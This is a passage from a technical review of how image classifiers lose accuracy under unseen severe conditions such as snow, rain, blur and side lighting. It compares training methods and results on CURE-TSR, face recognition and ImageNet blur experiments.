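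Learning theory has a similar split in the form of an upper limit. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a bound in which the error under new conditions is at most the sum of four terms:

1. the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type could reach in the new conditions
2. a term for the limited size of the training set
3. twice the average change in the labelling rule
4. twice the distance between the two sets of inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1

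The lowest possible error corresponds to difficulty, and the other terms limit the shortfall. If a person can always tell a blizzard picture from a light-snow picture, the distance is 1, and the bound only limits the error to 200% plus the other terms. Since error can't exceed 100% anyway, the bound is correct but useless in the case that a held-back test examines.

### A worked example with two features

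Suppose a classifier uses two features to distinguish stop signs (y = +1) from no-parking signs (y = −1), and the two signs are equally common. Feature 1 describes the symbol and has mean y in any weather. Feature 2 describes the colour and has mean 2y in mild snow, but severe snow hides the colour completely, so the feature's mean becomes 0. Both features have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

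A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights (w₁, w₂), adds the results and answers "stop" if the total is positive. For a stop sign whose features have means m₁ and m₂, the total has mean w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ and standard deviation √(w₁² + w₂²). Its accuracy is therefore

Φ((w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²))

With equal noise in both features, the best weights are proportional to the means. Training on mild data gives weights (1, 2), and the accuracy on mild signs is Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.236), or 98.7%. In severe snow only feature 1 contributes to the mean, while feature 2 still adds noise, so accuracy falls to Φ(1/√5) = Φ(0.447), or 67.3%. Training on severe data gives weights (1, 0), which exclude the colour, and the accuracy in severe snow is then Φ(1), or 84.1%.

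The drop is 31.5 points, calculated from unrounded figures. Difficulty accounts for 14.6 points (98.7% to 84.1%). The other 16.9 points, slightly more than half, are the shortfall from leaving severe snow out of training (84.1% to 67.3%).

The same drop can have a different cause. Suppose severe snow leaves the colour partly visible but shrinks the means of both features to a fifth, from y and 2y to 0.2y and 0.4y. The weights (1, 2) are still the best and again give an accuracy of Φ(0.447), or 67.3%. The drop is still 31.5 points, but all of it now comes from the difficulty of the condition, and the shortfall is zero. A team that saw only the held-back results could not tell whether training on severe data would add 17 points or nothing.

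In the original version, where the colour disappears, no classifier can exceed 84.1% in severe snow, because feature 2 contains no information about the sign. The score of 67.3% is therefore about 17 points below the best possible result, although it is 33 points below 100%. Accuracy on real pictures is limited too, for instance when faulty compression has moved the sign out of the frame, but nobody knows the exact limits. M(s) can also fall below the limit because the network is too simple or the training set too small. In real experiments, "difficulty" includes these weaknesses as well as the information that the weather destroyed.

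A classifier for a real car also has to work in mild weather, so its training set would contain both conditions. Linear discriminant analysis is a standard way of choosing the weights. When the features are uncorrelated within each class, as they are here, it sets each feature's weight to its mean divided by its variance. In an equal mix of mild and severe signs, feature 2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, because the noise and the difference between mild and severe signs each contribute 1 to the variance. The weights are therefore (1, 0.5). The table repeats this calculation for other mixes and measures each shortfall against the 67.3% of the classifier trained only on mild signs.

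| Severe share of training data | Weights | Accuracy, mild | Accuracy, severe | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 2) | 98.7% | 67.3% | – |
| 10% | (1, 1.32) | 98.6% | 72.7% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | (1, 0.5) | 96.3% | 81.4% | 14.2 points |
| 90% | (1, 0.15) | 90.0% | 83.9% | 16.6 points |
| 100% | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 16.9 points |

Training on severe data can lower accuracy in mild conditions. An equal mix of mild and severe data raises accuracy by 14.2 points in severe snow but lowers it by 2.4 points in mild snow, because the classifier must use the same pair of weights in both. If it also received the snow's severity as an input, it could use weights (1, 2) in mild snow and (1, 0) in severe snow and lose no accuracy in either. A large network may be able to estimate severity from the image and adjust, so this loss will not necessarily appear in practice.

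In this example, snow changes what the features indicate about a sign. When feature 1 is −0.5 and feature 2 is 1, the probability of a stop sign is 95% in mild snow and 27% in severe snow. The covariate shift assumption therefore fails for these two features, even though snow never changes a sign's label. The classifier trained on mild signs misreads so many severe ones because it keeps relying on colour.

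The table also shows that M(s) depends on the comparison classifier. The shortfall is 16.9 points against a specialist trained only on severe signs, and 14.2 against a generalist trained on an equal mix. With the generalist, the difficulty rises by the same amount that the shortfall falls, from 14.6 to 17.3 points. Those 17.3 points are the sum of the 2.4 points the generalist loses on mild signs and its 14.9-point drop between mild and severe signs. If only 10% of the comparison classifier's training data is severe, the shortfall is 5.4 points, although the classifier under test has not changed. The specialist gives a better estimate of the ceiling, but a carmaker would install something closer to the generalist.

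### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn

Linear discriminant analysis estimates only a few numbers in this example, so a modest amount of severe data is enough. Other problems need far more data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) studied adversarial changes, small alterations that an opponent chooses to cause an error. They constructed problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no algorithm can learn a robust one without an exponential amount of data.

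Each example in their construction has d features. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign matches the label. A classifier that uses only this number is always right until an opponent sets the number to zero. The classifier must then use the rule for the other features, which it has learned only for combinations that appeared in training.

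With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 features. The first 22 have about 4.2 million combinations, so training covers at most 1.2% of them. The classifier can only guess on the rest, so its average accuracy against the opponent stays below 51%, even though someone who knew the whole rule could classify every example correctly.

Prach and Lampert also proved that an exponential number of examples is enough whenever a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded. For example, with 23 features between 0 and 1 and a robust classifier that tolerates changes of up to 0.5 in each, about 310 million examples give 99% accuracy against changes of up to 0.25. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, they found that performance depended much less on the amount of data. Doubling the training set raised the accuracy they could guarantee against small changes by about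 5%.

The theorem shows that M(s) can be far below the ceiling even when training includes the tested condition. In the construction, the ceiling is 100%, but a classifier trained on 50,000 examples with the last feature set to zero would still do little better than chance. The theorem does not show that learning to read signs in blizzards takes exponential data, because snow is not an opponent and changes a picture far more than the attacks in the theorem do. But if heavy snow erased an easy cue and left only a complicated one, a comparison classifier trained on a few thousand blizzard pictures might also score poorly. The shortfall would then look small because the comparison classifier had too little data, and a team might wrongly conclude that collecting more blizzard pictures was pointless.

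## Experiments that train on mild conditions and test on severe ones

Robey ran his severity experiment on five of the 12 challenges in CURE-TSR: snow, shadow, haze, rain and decolorization (loss of colour). For each challenge, he first trained an image generator to turn level 0 pictures into level 1 pictures. He then trained classifiers on the same level 0 and level 1 pictures using six methods, tested them on levels 2 to 5, and reported their accuracy across five trials. Every classifier used the small four-layer network from the November 2020 paper.

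Level 1 gives these methods little to work with, because its snow, rain and haze are too light to trouble a human observer.

### How the generator makes training pictures

The generator is an existing design called MUNIT, which splits a picture into two codes. The content code holds features such as the symbol on the sign, and the style code holds features such as the weather. To add snow to a clean sign, MUNIT keeps the content code, takes a new style code from the range it has learned for snowy pictures, and builds a picture from the two. The style code plays the part of δ in G(x, δ). MUNIT needs only a set of clean pictures and a set of snowy ones, which don't have to show the same signs.

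MDA chooses δ at random, MRT keeps the worst of several random draws, and MAT follows the gradient from δ = 0. The number after a method's name is the number of copies, draws or steps, so MRT-10 draws ten sets and MDA-5 makes five copies of each picture.

MRT's search for hard alterations is weaker than its description suggests. In the pseudocode that Robey and colleagues published, MRT compares whole batches of 64 pictures, and hard and easy alterations largely cancel out within each batch. If the loss on one picture has a standard deviation of 1 across random alterations, the average over 64 independent pictures has a standard deviation of 1/8. The worst of ten draws is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so MRT-10 raises the average loss by about 0.19. Choosing the worst of ten for each picture separately would raise it by about 1.5.

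The range of δ also limits how severe the generated weather can be. In the November 2020 paper, Robey and colleagues kept every component of δ between −1 and 1, while MUNIT is trained with style codes drawn from a standard normal distribution. They used two components for small pictures such as house numbers, and in that case the range covers about 47% of the distribution. The methods therefore trained on fairly typical examples of the snow the generator had learned, and nothing pushed them towards heavier snow. The team left other ranges to future work.

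### Results on CURE-TSR

The table gives Robey's results in percent. It omits MRT-1, which scored within 1.7 points of MRT-10 throughout.

| Challenge | Test level | Standard | PGD | MRT-10 | MDA-5 | MAT-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 2 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| | 3 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| | 4 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| | 5 | 52.8 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 58.3 |
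| Decolorization | 2 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 78.2 |
| | 3 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| | 4 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 73.3 |
| | 5 | 69.5 | 74.3 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 69.7 |
| Shadow | 2 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 90.6 |
| | 3 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| | 4 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| | 5 | 76.4 | 73.6 | 79.5 | 80.6 | 76.0 |
| Haze | 2 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 75.8 |
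| | 3 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| | 4 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 50.5 |
| | 5 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 47.0 |
| Rain | 2 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 72.0 |
| | 3 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| | 4 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 66.2 |
| | 5 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 63.3 |

The generator succeeded most clearly on snow. Between levels 2 and 5, standard training lost 35.2 points and MRT-10 lost 21.8, so MRT-10's lead grew from 2.2 points to 15.6. This lead came from random variety in very light snow, and the search for difficult pictures added nothing to it. MRT-1, which draws a single random set and so has nothing to choose from, scored 68.4% at level 5, the same as MRT-10, and MDA-5 scored 68.5%.

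Robey concludes that the gap between his methods and the others widens as the test gets harder. For MRT-10, this holds for snow, decolorization and shadow. On haze, its lead over standard training peaked at 14.8 points at level 4 and shrank to 9.2 at level 5. On rain, the lead stayed between 0.6 and 1.2 points at every level. Robey attributes this small gain to rain changing the pictures less than the other challenges do.

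MAT-10 does not fit the conclusion. On rain at level 5 it scored 17.1 points below standard training, but it was already 13.7 points behind at level 2. Most of the deficit therefore comes from MAT-10 producing a worse classifier for rain of any strength, not from extrapolating to heavy rain.

The haze results also show that the steps between levels can be uneven in difficulty. The CURE-TSR team raised the haze layer's opacity by 10 percentage points at each level, but classifiers with standard training lost 24 points between levels 3 and 4 and less than 4 between levels 4 and 5. If levels 4 and 5 were withheld from training, most of the added difficulty would therefore come from the step to level 4.

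### The test level can change the ranking

On decolorization, standard training beat MRT-10 by 88.4% to 85.0% at level 2 but lost to it by 69.5% to 80.6% at level 5. MRT-10 overtook standard training between levels 3 and 4. A team that tested at only one level would therefore reject the generator at level 2 but adopt it at level 5.

The right choice depends on how often each level will occur in use. If level 2 and level 5 were the only conditions on the road, MRT-10's gains on the severe pictures would outweigh its losses on the mild ones once level 5 accounted for more than about 23% of the signs. MRT-10 also has the higher average over the four test levels, 83.0% against 81.1%, but that average gives each level equal weight, which was not chosen to match how often the levels occur on a road.

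Pictures with altered colours may have taught MRT-10 to rely on shapes. This would produce the same trade-off as in the two-feature example, where a classifier that relied less on colour did better in severe snow and worse in mild snow. Another possible explanation is that the generator blurs or distorts pictures slightly, which reduces accuracy somewhat in all conditions and has benefits that outweigh that loss only when the colours are nearly gone. Running standard training on pictures that had passed through the generator with their colours unchanged would help to distinguish between these explanations.

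The best method for shadow also depends on the level. MAT-10 came first at levels 2 and 3, but at level 5 it fell slightly below standard training, and MRT-1 came first with 81.0%.

The direction of the test made a similar difference with house numbers. Robey trained classifiers on SVHN photos of medium contrast and tested them on photos of higher and lower contrast. On high contrast, MDA-5 scored 44.0%, the lowest of the five methods tested and 6 points below standard training. On low contrast, it scored 71.9%, the highest of the five and 8.4 points above standard training. His generator had been trained on photos of every contrast, so the high and low contrasts were new only to the classifiers.

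Testing on high contrast was probably harder than testing on low contrast. Robey and colleagues measured contrast as the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values, and they defined low as under 80, medium as 90 to 100 and high as over 190. Medium is therefore much closer to low than to high. If the thesis used the same limits, its high-contrast photos were much further from the training data than its low-contrast ones. That would fit the standard training results of 50.0% on high contrast and 63.5% on low.

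### Differences between repeated runs

Two runs of the same method produce different classifiers because training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. Robey's table gives one figure for five trials without the spread between them, so the smaller gaps between methods are hard to judge.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues repeated each of their CURE-TSR experiments five times with a similar network and tested some of the differences statistically. At snow level 5, MDA and MAT differed by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 1.9. At rain level 5, MAT led MDA by 4.1 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.2. These intervals imply that single runs of the same method had a standard deviation of about 1 point on snow and 2 points on rain.

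If Robey's trials varied by similar amounts, the 15.6-point lead on snow is far too large to be due to chance, but the 1.2-point lead on rain could easily be. Standard training's 3.4-point lead over MRT-10 on mild decolorization falls between these two cases, although chance is less likely because standard training also beat MRT-10 at level 3.

### The same baseline in three papers

Three papers report results for standard training at rain level 5 on the same dataset with nearly the same network, so comparing them is a useful check on whether results carry over from one paper to another.

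| | Robey, thesis | Robey and colleagues, November 2020 | Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures for standard training | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 0 and 2 | Level 0 |
| Standard training, rain level 5 | 80.4% | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, rain level 5 | 81.3% | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Largest change PGD makes to a colour value | 0.3 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| PGD search steps | 20 | 20 | 10 |

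The three scores for standard training span 22.5 points, more than the gap between the best and worst methods in most of Robey's comparisons. In Robey's like-for-like comparison on rain, MRT-10 gains 1.2 points over standard training, but comparing its 81.6% with the 57.9% from another paper would suggest a gain of almost 24 points.

The cut-off cannot explain the whole pattern. For rain, accuracy rises from 57.9% at k = 0 to 80.4% at k = 1, then falls to 66.9% at k = 2. It should keep rising if heavier rain in training helps with heavier rain in testing. Haze also breaks the expected order. At level 3, standard training scored 78.8% after training on levels 0 and 1 but 55.2% after training on levels 0 and 2, although level 2 is closer to the test. Snow and decolorization do follow the expected order at level 5, where accuracy rises from 52.8% to 60.9% for snow and from 69.5% to 78.8% for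 decolorization.

A general difference in quality cannot explain it either. The PGD classifier of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues (2026) correctly classified 96.6% of signs at snow level 2, compared with 88.4% for Robey's, but it was 27 percentage points less accurate at rain level 5. Robey also found rain much easier than snow at level 5, while Martínez-Martínez and colleagues describe rain as harder than snow.

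Several other things changed along with the cut-off. The 2026 team trained on 19,610 clean pictures. The original CURE-TSR training set has 7,292 clean pictures of real signs, so about 12,000 of the team's pictures must show simulated ones. A classifier trained mostly on simulated signs may handle rain differently in pictures of real Belgian streets. If the earlier experiments used a different mix of real and simulated signs, the baseline would differ for every challenge.

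Results may also depend on when in training a team measures accuracy. In a comparison of four network designs elsewhere in his chapter, Robey reports average *peak* accuracy. If that means the best result during training, the choice of stopping point depended on the withheld pictures. That would favour methods whose accuracy rises and then declines, a pattern Robey observed when he tested standard training on digits with unfamiliar background colours. It is unclear whether the severity results are also peaks.

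The 9-point gap between the November 2020 paper and the 2026 paper could be due entirely to the level 2 labels, to the mixture of real and simulated signs, or to both. The high score in the thesis must have some further cause. To tell these causes apart, one program would have to train the same network on the same signs three times, with level 0 alone, with levels 0 and 1, and with levels 0 and 2. The network is small enough to train quickly.

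The baselines also moved between the two versions of Robey's work in experiments that had no severity cut-off to change. Both versions include a test that trains on low-contrast photos and tests on high-contrast ones:

| Standard training, low to high contrast | Thesis | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 35.2% | 55.9% |
| GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs | 67.0% | 44.5% |

One score is about 21 points higher in November and the other is about 22 points lower. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that they set their limits for low and high contrast somewhat subjectively, so the two versions may have sorted the photos differently. Scores from two experiments with the same name, dataset and research team can differ by more than the scores of most of the methods do.

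### Why MAT is last in one paper and first in another

In the thesis, MAT-10 was by far the weakest method on rain. In the 2026 paper it was the strongest, whether the team trained it on generated rain of severity 2 or severity 5. The version trained on severity 5 scored 62.8% at rain level 5, against 59.5% for MRT and 59.2% for MDA, but that comparison belongs with experiments on severe training data.

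MAT scored 63.3% in the thesis and 62.8% in that 2026 result. The ranking reversed because the other methods fell from about 80% to about 59%, so an improvement in MAT isn't needed to explain its first place in 2026. The similarity between MAT's two scores may be a coincidence, since the two versions trained on different rain.

MAT trained at severity 2 reached 70.2%, the best result on withheld rain in that paper if that rain counts as withheld, which is uncertain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues define severity as a limit on how much variation the generator may apply during training. If the generator had learned from level 5 rain, it would still have passed on information from above the cut-off, even when run at a low setting.

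Robey attributes MAT's poor results to its search method, which takes small steps from a fixed starting point and so explores only nearby alterations, while random draws cover the whole range. The 2026 experiments partly tested this idea with two hybrids, one that starts MAT's search from a random δ and one that starts it from the worst δ that MRT can find. If a poor starting point were the problem, the hybrids should do better than MAT. They matched it on mild and moderate rain, and at level 5 the second hybrid scored 60.1%, below MAT's 62.8%. Local search was evidently not a handicap in these experiments, although it may have been one with Robey's generators.

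MAT's rank also varied in experiments by Robey's team. In November 2020, the team gave the generators unlabelled pictures from the test condition. MAT then came first on rain, with 75.3% to MRT's 75.2%, and on haze, with 74.6% to 72.5%. On brightness, it beat MRT by 14 points for German traffic signs but trailed it by 19 for house numbers.

The results also depend on the network. When Robey added a third convolutional layer to a classifier for dark house numbers, standard training improved from 49.3% to 59.6% and MRT-10 from 77.1% to 82.5%. MAT-10 fell from 60.6% to 32.1%, from well above standard training to well below it. A result for MAT with one network and one generator is therefore weak evidence about MAT in general.

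The name MDA also refers to different procedures. The version in the thesis makes five altered copies of each picture, the one in the November 2020 paper makes three, and the one in the 2026 paper makes one. The one-copy version is the same as what Robey calls MRT-1.

### Confidence above the cut-off

A driver-assistance system can ignore a sign prediction made with low confidence, so it matters whether a classifier's errors in heavy rain come with high or low confidence. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error. They grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. Predictions made with 70% confidence add no calibration error if 70% of them are correct.

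At rain level 5, the calibration error exceeded 30% for both standard training and PGD. AugMix did far worse, classifying 29.7% of signs correctly with a calibration error of 54.6%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84%; otherwise it was lower. Filtering out low-confidence predictions would not have made such an overconfident classifier safe.

AugMix does better on some other kinds of variation. In a short paper at the 2024 AAAI conference, three members of the same team had compared it with generator-based methods on simple changes of brightness and contrast (Martínez-Martínez et al.). They reported that AugMix matched or beat the other methods on accuracy, while MAT often had the lowest calibration error. Unlike falling snow, these changes resemble the edits that AugMix already makes.

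### Generators from other datasets and combined conditions

A team without images of a severe condition may be able to use a generator that learned the condition from another dataset. Robey trained a brightness generator on German traffic signs and used it with CURE-TSR classifiers trained only on daylight images. On darkened signs, MRT-1 scored 73.0%, compared with 47.6% for standard training. On overexposed signs, MRT-1 did no better than standard training (65.9% against 66.0%), and only MAT-10 improved, to 72.8%.

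Two of the November 2020 experiments measure how much of MDA's benefit remains when its generator learns snow from other datasets. Both trained classifiers on clean CURE-TSR signs and tested them on snowy ones, and standard training scored 52.0% in both. MDA scored 74.5% with a generator that had learned snow from CURE-TSR itself, and 62.2% with one that had learned it from ImageNet and ImageNet-C. The gain over standard training was therefore 22.5 points with the first generator and 10.2 with the second. More than half of the larger gain came from learning the particular look of CURE-TSR's artificial snow rather than snow in general, and that part might not carry over to a real blizzard.

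Robey and colleagues also made tests harder by combining two conditions. They trained a separate generator for each condition and passed pictures through both in turn, so the classifiers trained on the combination without any real examples of it.

| Combined conditions in the test | Standard training | MDA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast, SVHN | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| Brightness and contrast, ImageNet, level 2 | 13.6% | 49.9% |
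| Brightness and snow, ImageNet, level 1 | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| Brightness and fog, ImageNet, level 1 | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| Contrast and fog, ImageNet, level 1 | 8.4% | 23.2% |

MDA scored higher every time, by 5 to 36 points. The last two rows combine level 1 fog with level 1 brightness and with level 1 contrast. Level 1 is the mildest level in ImageNet-C, but the classifier with standard training correctly classified half of the pictures in one row and a twelfth in the other. The two tests evidently differ greatly in difficulty, so a cut-off at level 1 does not keep a test mild when conditions occur together.

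### How much of the drop comes from missing data

Robey's results support a ranking of methods on each challenge at each test level, for one small network and a cut-off of 1. They also give a little evidence about causes. At snow level 5, standard training misread 47.2% of the signs, while MRT-10, which used the same network and the same real pictures, misread 31.6%. Heavy snow had therefore not made the other 15.6% of signs unreadable, and a third of standard training's errors were avoidable without any severe data. A classifier of this kind can read at least 68.4% of the signs at this level, but the most it could read is unknown, and so is how far these methods fall short of it.

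The floor is less informative for rain. MRT-10 removed only 1.2 points of error at level 5, which could mean that few of the remaining errors are avoidable, or that a generator trained on imperceptible rain produced nothing useful for training the classifier. The November 2020 results somewhat support the second explanation. In that experiment the generator was trained on level 2 rain, and MRT beat standard training by 74.8% to 66.9% at level 5, even though only standard training had labels for level 2. But the standard training baseline was also 13.5 points lower than in the MRT-10 experiment, so part of MRT's larger lead may come from whatever weakened the baseline. Training a classifier on level 5 rain would show more directly how many of the errors are avoidable.

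## Experiments that put the hardest conditions back into training

Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997) nearly measured a shortfall in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, an early study of face recognition. They first tested on conditions withheld from training, then added pictures harder than the test pictures to the training set and repeated the test.

### Faces lit from the side

The team used 330 real photos of five people from the Harvard Robotics Laboratory. Each person sat still while the main light moved around them in steps of 15 degrees. A light near the camera shows the whole face, while a light far to one side leaves much of it in shadow, so the angle of the light works as a severity scale. There are 30 photos with the light within 15 degrees of the camera, 45 at 30 degrees, 65 at 45 degrees, 85 at 60 degrees and 105 at 75 degrees.

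In the experiment the team called extrapolation, they trained on the 30 near-frontal photos and tested at angles up to 45 degrees. In the one they called interpolation, they added all the 75-degree photos to the training set and tested at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. They tested on the 45-degree photos in both experiments.

The team compared four methods of naming the person in a photo:

- **Correlation** finds the training photo whose pixels match best and gives the name of the person in it.
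- **Eigenface** first reduces each photo to a few numbers, called components, that capture as much as possible of the variation among all the training photos. Some versions drop the first three components, which mostly record lighting.
- **Fisherface** chooses components that differ a lot between people but little between photos of the same person.
- **Linear subspace** relies on a fact about matte surfaces without shadows: every photo of such a surface from one viewpoint is a weighted sum of three basic photos. The method picks the person whose weighted sums come closest to the test photo.

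The table gives the share of 45-degree photos that each method got wrong.

| Method | Trained on near-frontal light | 75-degree photos added |
|---|---|---|
| Fisherface | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Linear subspace | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Eigenface, 10 components, first three dropped | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| Correlation | 33.9% | 21.5% |
| Eigenface, 10 components | 41.5% | 33.9% |
| Eigenface, 4 components, first three dropped | 41.5% | 60.0% |
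| Eigenface, 4 components | 47.7% | 75.4% |

No two methods changed places, so even someone who had the 75-degree photos could have used the held-back test to choose the right method. The test would have been a worse guide to the error rates. But there were only 65 test photos, and Fisherface went from three mistakes to none and linear subspace from six to one, so neither experiment shows convincingly which of these two is better.

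The four-component Eigenface's error rose sharply to 75.4%, barely better than the 80% expected from guessing among five people. Belhumeur and colleagues explain that Eigenface retains variation due to lighting because its components capture the greatest variation of any kind. The 75-degree photos added a lot of this variation, which probably took up most of the four components and left little to tell people apart. With ten components, the extra photos reduced the error at 45 degrees but raised it from 4.4% to 11.1% at 30 degrees.

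Some of the improvement in the better methods may come from having more photos of any kind. The training set grew from 30 photos to 135, or from 6 to 27 per person, so the experiment changed both the number of photos and the severity of the conditions. The team had already used every near-frontal photo in the collection, but it could have kept the training set at 30 photos, with half of them at 75 degrees.

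The 45-degree photos were never used in training, so the right-hand column shows interpolation rather than matched accuracy. Fisherface's held-back accuracy at 45 degrees was 95.4%, so training on 45-degree photos could have added at most 4.6 points. For the ten-component Eigenface, it could have added up to 41.5 points.

### A direct measurement with blur

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, varied the severity of blur in the training photos while keeping the number of photos the same. They fine-tuned VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet's mostly sharp photos, for three passes through the ImageNet training set. In each run they blurred a different selection of the photos.

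The blur imitates an out-of-focus lens by spreading every point over a disc. A radius of 4 pixels gives moderate blur, and a radius of 8 gives severe blur. The team counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

| Photos used for fine-tuning | Accuracy, sharp | Accuracy, radius 4 | Accuracy, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.9% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
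| Sharp and radius 4 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 66.9% |
| Sharp and radius 8 | 91.0% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Sharp and radii 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 90.6% | 89.4% | 87.0% |
| Radius 8 only | 16.1% | 67.0% | 88.4% |

With the cut-off at radius 4, held-back accuracy at radius 8 is 66.9%. Matched accuracy is 87.9%, so the shortfall is 21 points.

The classifier trained up to radius 4 lost 24.5 points between sharp and severely blurred photos. Only 3.5 of those points are due to the difficulty of the condition, and the other 21, or 86% of the drop, are due to the missing training data. Once the same network had trained on severely blurred photos, it could use nearly all the information it needed from them. The held-back result alone could wrongly suggest that the blur had destroyed much of that information. Vasiljevic and colleagues likewise concluded that most of the loss came from training on sharp photos alone,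 rather than from the network's design or the blurred photos themselves.

The shortfall is about the same whichever classifier is used for comparison. It is 21.5 points against the specialist trained only on radius 8, and 20.1 points against the generalist trained on all four radii. But the specialist classifies only 16.1% of ordinary, sharp photos correctly, while the classifiers that also trained on sharp photos lost almost no accuracy on them.

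Withholding the moderate level lowered the score much less than withholding the severe one. The classifier trained on sharp and radius 8 photos scored 85.4% at radius 4, which was 4.5 points below the classifier that had trained on radius 4. Interpolation was therefore far easier than extrapolation for this kind of blur.

Training on moderate blur also helped little with severe blur, raising accuracy at radius 8 by only 6 points over the original network. Fine-tuning on sharp photos and simulated camera shake, with no out-of-focus photos, raised it by 21 points, to 82.4%. This is possibly because the camera-shake patterns could spread a point over an area 17 pixels wide, about the width of the radius-8 disc. Limiting the severity of one kind of blur therefore does little to keep severe blur out of training if the training set also includes strong blur of another kind.

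The team also tried sharpening the blurred photos with software before giving them to the original network. Even when the software was given the exact blur to remove, this worked less well than fine-tuning the network on a mixture of sharp and blurred photos, which supplied the data missing from its original training.

VGG-16 is an old network, and the blur was artificial and uniform across each photo. The 21 points were measured on one network under one condition, so they are not a reliable estimate for snow on traffic signs.

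### Generated snow and rain in training

In 2026, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained versions of each generator-based method on CURE-TSR at severity 2 and at severity 5, which allows a comparison between milder and more severe training weather. Both versions used one altered copy of each clean picture, so the amount of training data stayed the same, whereas it had changed in the face experiments.

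On level 5 snow, training at severity 5 gave a modest advantage of 2 to 3 points for MRT and for a hybrid that starts MAT's search from a random alteration. MDA, MRT and MAT all scored about 76% when trained at this severity. Training at severity 2 gave slightly better calibration on mild snow. MAT's calibration error on level 2 snow was 3.6%, compared with 4.1% after training at severity 5.

On level 5 rain, the more severe training pictures made the classifiers worse:

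| Method | Trained on severity 2 rain | Trained on severity 5 rain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT | 70.2% | 62.8% | −7.4 points |
| MDA | 66.1% | 59.2% | −6.9 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain either change. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 2 points, as the team's confidence interval for rain implies, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Both changes are more than five times that size.

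Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that training at severity 5 makes classifiers more robust to extreme distortion, and they call MAT's success with severity 2 rain surprising. But MDA trained on severity 2 rain also beat every method trained on severity 5 rain. Their general conclusion relies on the snow results, and the rain results contradict it.

Accuracy fell on the severe pictures themselves, so this result is not explained by the compromise in the two-feature example, which lowered accuracy in mild conditions. The generator's heavy rain may look unlike the heavy rain in CURE-TSR, or it may have hidden so much of the sign that the classifier could learn little about the symbol. Training on the dataset's own level 5 rain would help to decide between these explanations. If accuracy then rose well above 70%, the generated pictures would be at fault. If it stayed near 60%, heavy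 rain itself would be poor training material for this small network.

The comparison Robey left open would use the dataset's own pictures from levels 2 to 5, whereas the 2026 classifiers trained on clean pictures and a generator's imitations of bad weather. The imitations may be worse than the originals, so the gain of 2 to 3 points on snow could understate what the real level 5 pictures would add. The loss on rain is even weaker evidence about the real pictures. The cut-offs also differ, because the milder training weather was severity 2 in the 2026 comparison and level 1 in Robey's.

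### When training data reverses the winner

In the face experiments, adding harder data did not change the ranking of the methods. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found a case where the ranking did change, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They compared people with networks on twelve kinds of altered photo, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. People in a laboratory saw each photo for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The study included 82,880 of these trials.

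Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photos did about as well as people on small changes of colour but worse on every other alteration, by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation. New networks were then trained from scratch on photos altered at strengths drawn from the test levels. They consistently beat people on the kind of alteration they had trained on.

Training on the hard conditions therefore takes the networks from performing worse than people to performing better. The results without that training are the better guide to how people and networks cope with something new, because people had never practised on many of these alterations either. The results with it show that the networks' earlier failures did not come from an inability to learn from noisy photos.

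The networks generalized poorly to kinds of noise they had not trained on. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance (one in 16, or 6.25%) on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. The two kinds of noise look similar to people. High accuracy on the condition a network trained on is therefore no evidence of general robustness.

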